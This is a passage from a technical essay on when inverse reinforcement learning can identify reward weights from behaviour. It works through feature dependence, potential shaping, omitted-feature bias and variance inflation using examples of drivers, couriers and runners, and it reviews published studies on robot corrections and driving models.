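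They left environments with uncertain outcomes as an open problem. Cao and colleagues give a condition for those environments, which requires that any state can be occupied at the same late step and that different sequences of actions lead to enough independent patterns of time spent in the states. The work of checking this directly grows exponentially with the length of the trip. Shehab and colleagues replaced the direct check with a polynomial-time test. For their grid, the test involves at most 1,500 linear equations in 475 unknowns, which are the 100 rewards and the values of 25 cells at each of 15 steps.

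### What the features rule out

Shehab and colleagues also tested two grids with obstacles. One had a strip of cells that an agent could leave but not enter. In the other, a wall forced an agent starting in the bottom-left corner to climb the left-hand column before it could go anywhere else. When the agent started inside the strip or at the bottom of the column, the reward was no longer identifiable, because arbitrary changes to the rewards in the strip or along the column left the optimal policy the same. Cao and colleagues describe the simplest case, a starting state that the agent can't return to. The agent collects that state's reward exactly once whatever it does, so adding to the reward affects no decision.

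Features can remove such ambiguities. Shehab and colleagues prove that the linear rewards that fit a policy are the intersection of the feature span and the set of all rewards that fit that policy. The rewards that fit form a flat sheet through the true reward, and the span is a flat sheet through zero. Even if both are large, they can meet in a single point. For example, no weighted sum of distances to two landmarks makes a chequerboard, so a researcher who uses only those distances can rule the chequerboard out. Adding the colour of the cell as a feature brings the ambiguity back.

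To test this, they placed a burger joint and a vehicle charging station in the grid with the wall. The two features were minus the distance to each landmark, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. The reward was now identifiable up to a constant wherever they put the landmarks. In three of the four placements they present, behaviour also fixed the constant, and so determined both weights exactly, but in the fourth the constant remained free.

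The constant reward is in the span of these two features only if the landmarks are in opposite corners. The two distances then add up to 8 from every cell, so a cell three steps from the burger joint is five from the charging station. Raising both weights by 0.3 lowers the reward of every cell by 2.4. Since every trajectory has 15 steps, their total rewards all fall by the same amount and behaviour does not change. The weights (0.5, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.5) therefore fit equally well, as do (0.3, 0), which describe an agent that doesn't care about charging at all.

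Shehab and colleagues count this placement as strongly identifiable, which is correct for the reward because it is determined up to an additive constant. But someone who wants to know how much the agent values burgers relative to charging learns only that the burger weight exceeds the charging weight by 0.3. Moving one landmark out of its corner removes nonzero constant functions from the span of the features, which makes both weights unique.

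This precision comes partly from the researcher's assumption. Suppose the agent also enjoys the left-hand column, which it has to climb anyway. The estimated landmark weights will be the same and fit its behaviour perfectly, but the estimate will omit the column, and no amount of data from this grid will reveal the omission.

### Features that cancel or never appear

The most familiar cause of an unidentified weight is linear dependence between features, as with the courier whose minutes were always twice the kilometres. Sometimes the dependence follows from how the features are defined. A researcher might record minutes moving, minutes stopped and total minutes, which for one trip could be 10, 5 and 15. Raising the weights on moving and stopped minutes by 1 and lowering the weight on total minutes by 1 changes the reward by 10 + 5 − 15 = 0, and the change is zero for every other trip too.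 Dropping one of the three features removes the dependence without limiting the rewards the model can represent, but it changes what the remaining weights mean. Without total minutes, for example, the weight on moving minutes includes the dislike of travel time in general.

A weight also cancels if its feature is the same for every available action. If all buses from a station cost €3, an observer cannot tell from a passenger's choice of bus how much she minds paying.

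A feature can also vary widely in the data and still have an unidentified weight. Suppose it rains on half the passenger's mornings, and she spends the same time waiting in the rain whichever bus she takes. Her time in the rain varies a lot from day to day, but her choice of bus doesn't affect it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour split the variance of a total into a part due to the person's actions and a part due to chance in the environment. Only the part due to actions enters the Hessian.

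Kim and colleagues give an extreme example in which the next state is completely random whatever the person does, and one state is worth 10 more than the rest. A soft-optimal person can't affect how often she visits that state, so she chooses all actions equally often, just as she would if every state were worth the same. Kim and colleagues use this example to criticize a formula that people often apply to uncertain environments, which makes a trajectory's probability proportional to its transition probabilities times the exponential of its total reward. With a temperature of 1, the formula implies that a trajectory with one visit to the good state is about 22,000 times as likely as an otherwise similar one with none, even though the person can't influence which one occurs.

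Finally, a feature may never appear. If a ferry is out of service for the whole period of the data, every trip has zero ferry minutes, and their weight could be any number. For a soft-optimal person this can only happen with places that are impossible to reach, because she tries every available action sometimes. (In a finite dataset, an option she takes once in 22,000 mornings will look much the same as one that doesn't exist.)

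A linear reward function can assign a reward even to a place nobody visits. If travel time is the only feature, an analyst can learn its weight from car journeys and multiply it by 40 minutes to get the reward for a 40-minute ferry crossing. This assumes that a minute on the ferry is as unpleasant as a minute in the car, which the car journeys can't show.

### Progress towards a fixed destination

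The runner's kilometres have the same total in every run, even though the feature looks informative. If x is her position, her progress in a step is x′ − x. Without discounting, this is potential shaping with Φ(x) = x − 10, the negative of the distance left to run. Φ is zero at the end because every run finishes at 10 km. A weight of w on progress therefore adds 10w to the total reward of every run.

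Two features can have the same problem in combination even when neither has it alone. Consider a walk from a car park to a mountain hut 300 m higher up. The ridge path climbs 500 m and descends 200 m, while the stream path climbs 350 m and descends 50 m. Metres climbed and metres descended both vary with the route, but their difference is always the 300 m gain in altitude, so altitude is the potential. A walker who dislikes only climbing, with a weight of −0.01 per metre, values the ridge path at −5 and the stream path at −3.5. A walker who dislikes only descending, with the same weight, values them at −2 and −0.5. Both walkers value the stream path 1.5 higher, so with a temperature of 1 they both take it 82 percent of the time. If they had to choose between a walk 300 m uphill and an otherwise equal one 300 m downhill, the walker who dislikes climbing would go downhill 95 percent of the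 time, and the other would go uphill 95 percent of the time.

The weight on progress can be identified when runs end at different distances. Suppose the runner may also stop after 8 km, for a total effort of 3. Compared with this short run, a fast start over the full distance adds 2 km and 1 unit of effort. The log ratio of their frequencies is therefore 2w₁ + w₂, where w₁ is the weight per kilometre and w₂ is the weight on effort. We already know from her choice between fast and slow starts that w₂ is −0.5. If she makes 62 full runs with a fast start for every 38 short ones, the log ratio is about 0.5, so w₁ is also about 0.5.

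The weight on progress can be identified only if the runner is free to choose the end point, though. If a coach sends her 10 km on Mondays and 8 km on Thursdays, total progress varies between days but is the same for all her options on any given day. Even thousands of such runs would give an analyst no information about the weight.

Discounting can also make the weight on progress identifiable. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 per half hour and the two ways of running 10 km now take equal discounted effort. Discounted progress is 7 + 0.9 × 3 = 9.7 for the fast start and 3 + 0.9 × 7 = 9.3 for the slow one. These differ by 0.4 because x′ − x is now the sum of a potential-shaping term, γx′ − x, and a small reward for being further along, (1 − γ)x′. If the runner makes a fast start on 55 percent of runs, the log ratio is 0.2, so the weight on progress must be 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

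I would not put much trust in such an estimate without a good reason for the discount factor.

With a factor of 0.99, the gap in discounted progress shrinks to 0.04, and the same 55 percent implies a weight of 5 instead of 0.5. With no discounting, no weight on progress can explain the 55 percent. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known because learning it from choices requires further assumptions or other information.

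### The action-difference rank test

A quicker check than the Hessian looks only at the features of the available actions. EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, a page of documentation for software that estimates these models, sets it out. Choose a reference action in each state and subtract its features from those of every other action. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix X, and stack the corresponding differences in reward in a vector y. The weights then have to satisfy

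y = Xw.

If the rank of X equals the number of weights, only one w solves this. Otherwise there is some non-zero vector v with Xv = 0, and w + v fits equally well.

Let the bus passenger's features be minutes and euros. If one bus takes 5 minutes longer than the reference bus, another takes 10 minutes less, and all three charge the same fare, the rows are (5, 0) and (−10, 0). The rank is one, but there are two weights, so the weight on euros can take any value without changing the passenger's choice among these buses.

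Features that depend only on the state always fail this test, because they are the same for every action and so all their differences are zero. Their weights may still be identified, because actions lead to different states. Suppose a cyclist at a junction can turn towards a lake or a factory, and the only feature, with weight w, is 1 beside the lake and 0 elsewhere. At the junction, the feature is 0 for both turnings. If the discount factor is 0.9, the temperature is 1 and the routes are otherwise equal, the value of turning towards the lake is 0.9w higher. If the cyclist turns that way 60 percent of the time, the log ratio of the two choice probabilities is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so w is about 0.45.

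Knowing that the reward depends only on the state can make it much easier to identify. Any difference between two actions must then come from the values of the states they lead to, so the choices give information about the value function, which Cao and colleagues' first theorem left free. Kang shows that a state-only reward is identified up to a constant if and only if every non-constant potential produces a shaping term that differs between actions in at least one state. The chequerboard fails this condition when every move changes the colour. The state-only assumption can also be tested. In a five-by-five grid with four actions, 25 state values must account for the policy's 75 independent probabilities, so most policies will not fit any state-only reward.

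EconIRL describes the rank test as sufficient but not necessary. It is sufficient only if the analyst already knows the differences in reward, y. The analyst can infer these from behaviour when there is a single choice, but with several choices, behaviour gives differences in Q, which include the value of everything that follows. For example, the runner's fast start covers 4 km more than the slow one in the first half hour, so a model with progress as its only feature passes the test. The weight on progress is still unidentified, because the slow start makes up the 4 km in the second half hour.

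## When a feature that matters is left out

A researcher who cannot identify a model's weights can usually get a unique answer by removing features. Removing a feature never creates an unidentified direction, because any change to the remaining weights that leaves behaviour the same would also do so in the larger model, and it often removes one. But it also shrinks the feature span, and if the true reward is no longer in the span, the unique answer is wrong.

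Suppose a soft-optimal driver with a temperature of 1 has reward weights of −0.1 per minute and −1 per toll. On every recorded trip, she chose between a toll road and a free road that takes 10 minutes longer. The extra 10 minutes lower her reward by 1, and so does the toll, so she takes each road half the time.

An analyst who leaves out tolls has only one weight to estimate, w per minute. The log ratio of toll-road trips to free-road trips is −10w in this model. The observed log ratio is 0, so only w = 0 fits. The model meets the rank condition, because the roads differ in minutes, and it predicts the observed shares perfectly. After 10,000 trips the standard error is 0.002, so the analyst will be very confident that the driver doesn't mind how long a trip takes, even though the true weight of −0.1 is fifty standard errors from the estimate.

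If the government then abolishes the toll, the analyst will predict that she keeps splitting her trips evenly, but she will take the faster road on 73 percent of them.

With tolls in the model, the equation becomes −10w₁ + w₂ = 0, where w₁ is the weight per minute and w₂ is the weight per toll. The true weights satisfy this equation, as do (0, 0) and (−0.3, −3), so the data no longer determine a unique solution. The time-only model had a unique solution because it fixed w₂ at zero, which Kang calls a restriction.

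The size of the error depends on which roads the analyst happened to observe. If the toll road saves T minutes, the time-only weight comes out as −0.1 + 1/T:

| Minutes saved by the toll road | Share of trips on the toll road | Fitted weight per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | +0.1 |
| 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 20 | 73% | −0.05 |
| 40 | 95% | −0.075 |

The driver is the same in every row. An analyst who saw only the 5-minute saving would conclude that she likes spending time in the car.

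### A projection that depends on the situations

Most datasets contain more than one kind of choice, and then a model with a missing feature usually can't fit all of them. The fitted weights are a compromise. EconIRL gives the formula for methods that first work out the differences in reward between actions and then fit weights to them. As before, y contains these differences and X the corresponding differences in features. If no weights satisfy y = Xw, the method finds the weights that minimise

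(y − Xw)ᵀ W (y − Xw),

where the matrix W sets how much each situation counts. If XᵀWX is invertible, the solution is

w = (XᵀWX)⁻¹ XᵀWy.

When a feature that matters is left out, the inferred reward is a projection of the true reward onto the span of the remaining features, meaning the closest reward those features can express. The weighting W determines which reward is closest, and it usually gives common situations more weight than rare ones.

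Suppose the driver also passes a junction where both roads are free and one is 10 minutes faster. The faster road is worth 1 more to her there, while at the toll junction the two roads are worth the same. If a share p of her trips go through the free junction and each trip counts equally, the projected weight is −0.1p per minute. With the same preferences, the weight is therefore −0.01 if a tenth of her trips go through the free junction and −0.09 if nine tenths do.

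Maximum likelihood, which most soft-optimal methods use, gives nearly the same answer. With half the trips at each junction, the projection is −0.05 and the maximum-likelihood estimate is −0.047. The fitted model predicts that she takes the faster road on 62 percent of trips at each junction. This matches her overall average, but the true shares are 50 and 73 percent. The error therefore doesn't show up in the overall average, but an analyst who checks each junction separately will see that something is missing.

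The free junction would also have identified the toll weight. Its equation, −10w₁ = 1, and the equation from the toll junction together give w₁ = −0.1 and w₂ = −1. In this example, the trips that show a feature is missing also make it possible to estimate its weight.

Leaving out a feature does less harm if it is unrelated to the remaining features. Suppose the toll is on the faster road at half the junctions and on the slower road at the other half. The projection then gives the correct weight, −0.1 per minute, but maximum likelihood gives −0.08. The analyst can't see the tolls, so the driver's reactions to them look like randomness. With the temperature fixed at 1, the model can fit this extra randomness only by shrinking the weight toward zero.

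EconIRL warns that a projection that is accurate for common choices can still give poor forecasts if a new policy or a change in the environment leads people to situations that the projection approximates badly. Abolishing the toll creates such a situation for the time-only model, because all the analyst's data came from choices in which saving time cost money.

### How much an omission can cost

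Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measured how much a missing feature can harm a learner who imitates an expert. The true reward is w*·φ(s), where the weight vector w* is scaled to length 1. The learner sees Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where the matrix A might drop some features or merge several into one. For example, a self-driving car has distance sensors and cameras, while the person teaching it thinks about the road in quite different terms.

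Some differences between policies are invisible to the learner. They are the vectors v with Av = 0. Haug and colleagues define the *teaching risk* as the most that an invisible difference of length 1 can matter to the true reward:

ρ(A; w*) = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

If A only drops features, the teaching risk is the length of the part of w* on the dropped features. It is 0 if those features don't matter and 1 if only they matter.

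Their main theorem bounds the loss. If the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations to within ε, as far as the learner can see, then the difference between their true performances is less than

ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam,

where diam is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The number σ(A), which is not a temperature here, is the least that A can stretch a unit vector perpendicular to all the invisible ones. It equals 1 if A only drops features. More demonstrations can reduce ε but have no effect on the other term.

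Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with five cells in a row, whose rewards from left to right are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal expert goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the last two cells. The learner could match everything it sees by doing the same at the left-hand end, which is the worst possible behaviour. The teaching risk is 1, because the middle cell has a reward of zero and so the whole of w* is invisible to the learner. An expert who instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right earns less but gives a safer demonstration, because the learner's worst possible imitation is then to alternate between the middle cell and the one to its left, which is much less bad.

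Haug and colleagues also tested the idea on a 20-by-20 grid with 100 features, one for each block of four cells. For each number of visible features from 1 to 100, five learners with random matrices A used Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to imitate an optimal expert. The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. But many did well even when the risk was fairly high, and Haug and colleagues call their bound "overly conservative". High risk did less harm when there was little discounting, because a learner could then do well by finding any one good region, even a distant one.

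The bound is loose partly because it uses the full distance between policies, including differences the learner has already observed and matched. For the driver choosing between the toll road and the free road, the two extreme policies differ by 10 minutes and one toll, a distance of 10.05. If a learner observes only minutes and matches them exactly, the theorem allows a loss of up to 10.05 in the driver's units of reward. Measuring time in hours reduces both the distance and the bound to 1.01. The actual loss is zero in both cases, because any policy that matches her minutes at this junction also matches her tolls.

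A positive teaching risk does not always show up in the data, even though the expert is pursuing something outside the learner's model. Haug and colleagues prove that when the risk is positive and the set of possible feature expectations has a smooth boundary, an expert who is optimal for the true reward looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. With finitely many states and actions, though, that set has flat sides and corners, and a policy at a corner can be optimal for many rewards. The commuter who always paid €2 to save five minutes on the ring road is at such a corner. Her choice is optimal for someone who dislikes both travel time and tolls, and also for someone who dislikes only travel time, so a model that assumes she is optimal but leaves out tolls would fit her exactly.

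Haug and colleagues let the teacher reveal features to the learner one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the teaching risk most. Across 100 random grids with 70 features to choose from, this worked much better than revealing features at random, but slightly worse than choosing whichever feature most improved the learner's next policy. That alternative takes far longer to compute because the teacher has to simulate the learner for every candidate feature. Computing the teaching risk requires knowing w*, so an analyst who is trying to find the weights has to look for signs of a missing feature in the behaviour instead.

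### Noticing that no weights fit

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues look for signs of a missing feature in how random a person's behaviour seems. They estimate the inverse temperature β along with the weights, instead of setting it by convention, and fix the scale by holding the length of the weight vector at 1. If some set of weights explains the person's behaviour well, the estimate of β will be high. If the person cares about something outside the model, the behaviour will look nearly random under every set of weights, and β will be low for all of them.

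In the study, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. The study compared 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

When the participants tried to keep the coffee away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the correct weights with a high β. For all 12 together, the most likely β was about 1, compared with 100 for the best single demonstration, because two people had come too close to the laptop. The model had no feature for keeping the coffee away from the participants' own bodies. When they tried to do this, the probability was spread over all the weight vectors at the lowest values of β, which reflected the robot's complete uncertainty about what they wanted.

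Bobu and colleagues then changed the starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now happened to avoid the laptop as well, and the robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took paths that avoided only their bodies, and confidence fell again when they pooled all 12. So the test can miss an omission when a feature in the model happens to vary with the missing one, which is also when the omission distorts the weights most.

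False alarms are also possible. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path went straight down and then along the tabletop. People's natural movements therefore looked like poor attempts at optimising the feature, even though they cared about it. A single demonstration gave no clear answer, but all 12 together did.

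People can also teach a robot by pushing it while it moves. For these corrections, Bobu and colleagues compare the actual push u with the gentlest push u* that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets how much effort matters to the person. If someone wants the cup nearer the table, they push it straight down, and u is close to u*. If they want the cup upright, their push may also change its height a little, but it will be an inefficient way of doing so. With another 12 people, β was significantly higher when the correction concerned a feature in the model (p = 0.0017).

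In a final study with 12 participants, the robot used this estimate as it learned, changing its weights less when a correction was probably about something outside its model. It carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and participants corrected it. When the robot's model included the relevant feature, the new method did about as well as one that learned fully from every push. When the model lacked the feature, the new method came closer to the intended behaviour (p = 0.001), and participants reported fewer unwanted changes. In those trials, the robot avoided learning something false about height, but it still never learned to hold the cup at the right angle because it had no feature for the angle.

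Applied to the toll driver, the method would set β to zero for the time-only model. This could mean that a feature is missing, but a driver who doesn't care about time, or who picks roads by tossing a coin, would produce the same data and the same β. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. They also expect the test to get weaker as models gain features, because with enough features some set of weights will explain almost any single demonstration. Only many varied demonstrations would then show that no one set of weights explains them all.

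### Comparing feature sets on human driving

Nobody knows the true weights of a real driver, so researchers judge a set of driving features by how well the fitted model reproduces recorded drives. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is a typical example. It learned a reward from 35 randomly chosen trajectories and measured the gap between the model's average features and the humans', the log-likelihood of the recorded trajectories, and how close the predicted trajectories came to the real ones. It then fitted a separate reward to each of several drivers and used it to interpret that driver's decisions. But a good score on these measures is little evidence that the weights are right. On the toll driver's trips, for example, the time-only model would have no gap in its one feature and the highest expected log-likelihood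 that any model could achieve.

Comparing two feature sets on the same drives is more informative. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) does this with 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. The researchers trained one model with a courtesy feature and one without it on 100 of the lane changes, then tested both on the other 53. The courtesy feature represents a driver's concern about inconveniencing others. The model with courtesy reproduced human driving better, which they took as evidence that courtesy helps explain how people drive.

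The result suggests that the model without courtesy was missing something, but it is weaker evidence that the missing thing was courtesy. A driver who waits for a bigger gap before changing lanes spares the car behind from braking, but also lowers the risk of a collision. If the other features understate how much drivers fear collisions, a courtesy feature would improve the fit even for drivers who don't care about others. To tell the two motives apart, researchers would need lane changes in which being considerate didn't also make the driver safer.

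Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Behavior Modeling Based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried various combinations of features, including some new ones, on car-following and lane changes from the CitySim dataset. They kept the reward linear and used only stretches of highway without on-ramps. Their final combination had 12.6 percent less planning error than the baseline on the training set and 14.4 percent less on the test set. Since the improvement was no smaller on the test set, the new features probably weren't just fitting noise. But both sets came from CitySim, and if two features nearly always occur together there, a model that puts the weight on the wrong feature will do well on both sets.

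Xu and colleagues also cut test error by 4.3 percent by improving their model of the surrounding vehicles, a change unrelated to what the driver wanted. Part of the error that remains after fitting a reward may therefore come from a poor model of the traffic, and a feature that happened to compensate for that model would also improve the fit.

Fitting the weights on one kind of road and testing them on another, where the features are correlated differently, would give better evidence about them. The toll driver's time-only weight would fail this test at the first free junction. Reporting whether the old weights changed when the researchers added new features would also help, since a large change would show that the old weights had been reflecting the effect of something else.

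### Building and choosing features automatically

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) says that no one can list all the relevant features of a real task in advance. Some researchers therefore learn the reward directly from raw descriptions of the state, such as positions and speeds, but the learning algorithm then has to discover both which features matter and how much. Others keep a linear reward and use an algorithm to build or choose the features.

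In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) start from a large collection of simple components, such as the car's lane, its speed and whether police are near. Their algorithm builds features by joining the relevant components with "and". For instance, "driving fast and near a police car" could become a feature with its own weight. A linear reward on the separate components can't penalize speeding only when police are near. Levine and colleagues point out that the learned reward can also be used in any new environment where the components are defined.

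Levine and colleagues compared their algorithm on a simulated highway with others that used the components as they were. One simulated expert, a "lawful" driver, averaged a speed of 2.41 on the simulation's scale. Levine and colleagues' algorithm mispredicted 22.9 percent of this driver's actions and averaged a speed of 2.31. Abbeel and Ng's method mispredicted 38.6 percent, only slightly better than a random policy's 42.7 percent, and averaged a speed of 1.05. Levine and colleagues attribute such failures to irrelevant features, which overwhelm methods that can't discard them. A version of a rival algorithm that began with only a relevant speed feature produced a misleading fit. It matched the lawful driver's average speed exactly, but it sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, which the lawful driver avoided doing.

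Combining components can easily make some directions unidentified again. "Fast with police near" and "fast with no police near" add up to "fast", so a reward that contains all three has the same problem as one with moving, stopped and total minutes. Ten yes-or-no components have 1,024 complete combinations, and if every state has a different one, weighted sums of these combinations can represent any function of the state, including the chequerboard bonus from the grid with the burger joint, which a short list of distances had ruled out. Keeping only the relevant combinations reduces this problem, but it can't show that the discarded ones have zero weight.

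*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2011) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which represents the reward as a flexible function of the features and assumes that similar situations have similar rewards. The method also estimates how relevant each feature is. It can capture more complicated preferences than a weighted sum, but it no longer gives a single number for what a minute is worth.

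In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues keep the hand-made features and learn one more. They repeatedly asked 15 licensed drivers to choose between two simulated drives. The hand-made features were staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding collisions. The extra feature was a small neural network that took as input the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from another car. Each driver answered 70 questions for training, 30 for choosing among trained networks, and then 75 for testing. The learned feature improved prediction accuracy by 2 to 21 percent for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-made features already predicted best.

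For most of these drivers, the four hand-made features left something out, but it is harder to say what. For one driver, the learned feature had a sharp peak when the car pointed straight down the road, so it partly duplicated the hand-made heading feature and made that feature's weight ambiguous. If the reward is N + 0.5h, where N is the learned feature and h is the heading feature, then replacing N with N + 0.3h and lowering the weight on h to 0.2 gives exactly the same reward. Katz and colleagues keep the network's output between −1 and 1, which limits such substitutions but doesn't rule them out. The weights on lane position and speed are ambiguous for the same reason, since the network receives both as inputs. When Katz and colleagues tried adding more than one learned feature, the features were redundant.

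EconIRL notes that the internal parameters of a neural network are never unique, since swapping two of its hidden units changes them without changing the reward. This is harmless because nobody interprets those parameters. However, adding a network alongside hand-made features can also make the weights on those features ambiguous, which is a problem because researchers interpret those weights.

*Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) starts with every state variable, its square and the product of every pair as candidate features. A state with d variables gives d + d(d+1)/2 candidates, or 14 for 4 variables and 230 for 20. A policy that matches the expert's expected value for every candidate also matches the means, variances and covariances of the expert's state variables. To choose among the candidates, the method estimates each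 expert trajectory's probability from how densely the recorded states cluster around it. In a soft-optimal model, log probability should rise in line with reward, so the method ranks each candidate by how strongly its total over a trajectory correlates with the log probability. It keeps the highest-ranked candidates, then estimates their weights.

The experiments covered three standard control problems. Policies trained on the selected features balanced a pole on a moving cart for an average of 455 steps out of a possible 500, compared with 115 for policies trained on all the candidate features and 93 for those trained on hand-picked features. On a two-link arm that has to swing up to a target height, the selected features and the full set both worked, while the hand-picked ones failed completely. On a pendulum, all three sets did about equally well.

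Baimukashev and colleagues compared policies rather than weights, and the pole-balancing task shows why this matters. Its true reward was 1 for every step the pole stayed up. The candidate features can't be combined to make a constant, so no weighted sum of them equals this reward. The learned reward therefore misdescribed the task, but the policy trained on it still kept the pole up for most of the time allowed.

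For the pendulum, adding squared features creates an unidentified direction. The standard description gives the angle as a cosine and a sine, which are linearly independent, but their squares always add up to 1. Since every trial lasts equally long, raising the weights on both squares by the same amount changes every trial's total reward equally. Demonstrations therefore can't identify this direction, and the same is true of the weights on the landmarks in opposite corners of the grid.

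Scoring candidate features one at a time can also discard features that matter. The toll driver takes both roads equally often, so every trip has the same probability, and neither minutes nor tolls correlate with that probability. The ranking would put both features at the bottom, though they are the only two things she cares about.

Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, extended the method to products of three variables and more complicated simulated robots. The earlier method estimated a trajectory's probability by treating successive states as independent, and they improved this estimate by using pairs of consecutive states. The learned rewards had 10 to 20 parameters, compared with 609 for the neural networks in rival methods. The resulting policies scored higher than those from hand-made features on all four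 robots. On a two-legged walker, for example, the average score was 3,108 with selected features, 1,233 with hand-made ones and 4,242 for the expert.

Some methods score candidate features one at a time because there are often far more candidates than demonstrations, and an ordinary regression on all of them would overfit. With so many candidates, many different sets of weights fit the recorded trajectories equally well. Keeping only the 10 or 20 highest-ranked candidates gives a manageable answer, but it sets the weights of all the others to zero because of their rank.

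Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, compare sets of features and penalise complexity. For each set, they find the weights under which small changes to the expert's policy would improve it least, since no small change can improve an optimal policy. They then add a penalty to the remaining error and choose the set with the lowest total. The penalty grows with the number and size of the features and shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of demonstrations, so the method allows more complex models as demonstrations increase.

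In a test on a simulated control problem, the method chose among five nested sets of polynomial features, the third of which was the smallest that contained the true reward. With 1,000 demonstrations, the error fell until the third set and then stayed almost flat, so the penalty made the third set the best choice on average over 50 trials. In a few trials, the method chose a smaller set, which left out part of the true reward. Finding the smallest adequate set is useful, but researchers studying people can't be certain, as in this test, that one of their candidate sets is adequate.

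Penalizing complexity would not help the analyst with the toll driver. At the toll junction, time alone predicts her choices exactly as well as time and tolls together, so any penalty favours leaving tolls out, however many trips the analyst records. She behaves differently at the free junction, and a model without tolls can't fit both. The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule of this kind, subtracts half the logarithm of the number of observations from the log-likelihood for each extra weight. About 80 trips, split evenly between the two junctions, would typically be enough for it to favour including tolls.

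## Correlated features and noise in human data

Suppose an improvement to the coast road cuts the courier's trip on it from 30 minutes to 29. The minutes are no longer exactly twice the kilometres, so the courier's choices now identify the weights on time and distance. In practice, the two weights are still hard to estimate separately. With weights of −0.1 per minute and 0 per km, and a temperature of 1, the courier takes the bridge, valley and coast routes on 48.1, 32.3 and 19.6 percent of trips. With weights of 0 per minute and −0.18 per km, the shares are 47.5, 33.2 and 19.3 percent. An analyst would need about 11,000 trips to tell these two sets of weights apart at the 95 percent level.

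Weights like these are *weakly identified*, meaning that they are unique in principle, but slight noise or too little data changes the estimate a lot. The Hessian's eigenvalue in some direction is positive but very small, so more data helps, but only slowly. If identification failed exactly, that eigenvalue would be zero and more data would not help. How small the eigenvalue is depends on the person's weights. For example, someone who takes the same route on all but one trip in a thousand reveals little about the alternatives, even if the routes' features are quite different.

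### How correlation inflates the error

For a single soft-optimal choice between options with two features, the variance of the estimated weight on feature 1 after n choices is about

σ² / (n · s₁² · (1 − ρ²)),

where σ is the temperature, s₁ is the standard deviation of the feature across the person's choices, and ρ is its correlation with the other feature. The factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is the *variance inflation*, which is the price of having to estimate both weights at once. It is about 10 when ρ is 0.95, 50 when ρ is 0.99 and 500 when ρ is 0.999. The courier's minutes and kilometres have a correlation of 0.9985, which inflates the variance 341 times and the standard error 18 times. After 10,000 trips, the standard error of the weight per minute is 0.054, compared with 0.003 if the analyst already knew the weight on distance.

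The forecast for the new motorway is just as uncertain. A courier who cares only about time would take it on 73 percent of trips, but after 10,000 trips on the old roads, the 95 percent interval for that share still runs from 27 to 95 percent.

Identifiability depends on how features are correlated across the options a person can choose from. If all of Monday's deliveries are longer and slower than Tuesday's, minutes and kilometres will be correlated in the dataset, but this does not make their weights harder to identify if the two features vary independently across the routes available on each day. With more than two features, checking pairwise correlations isn't enough. If moving minutes and stopped minutes are uncorrelated and have equal variance, total minutes, their sum, has a correlation of only 0.71 with each of them, yet the three weights cannot be identified. The general formula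 replaces ρ² with R², the share of a feature's variance that the other features jointly predict, which is 1 in this example.

### What a 1/n rate guarantees

The 1/n rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in May 2026 might seem to offer some reassurance. Their upper bound assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λ, is above zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error is then at most a constant times

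d⋆ log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²),

where n is the number of demonstrations, B limits how large the feature totals of a trajectory can be, and d⋆ is the *effective dimension*. If outcomes are certain and the model is correct, d⋆ is the temperature times the number of weights. The bound applies only once n is large enough, and the number required grows as λ shrinks.

Their lower bound applies when outcomes are certain and the model is correct. Even if the analyst has already narrowed the weights down to an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, for any estimator and large n, that neighbourhood contains weights for which the estimator's squared error is at least a constant times σd/n with probability at least one half, where d is the number of weights.

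Both results measure the error in the Hessian norm, which multiplies the squared error in each direction by the Hessian's eigenvalue there. Along a direction with eigenvalue λᵢ, the variance of the estimate is about σ/(nλᵢ). Multiplying by λᵢ gives σ/n, so every direction contributes the same amount to the total error, however poorly the data determine it.

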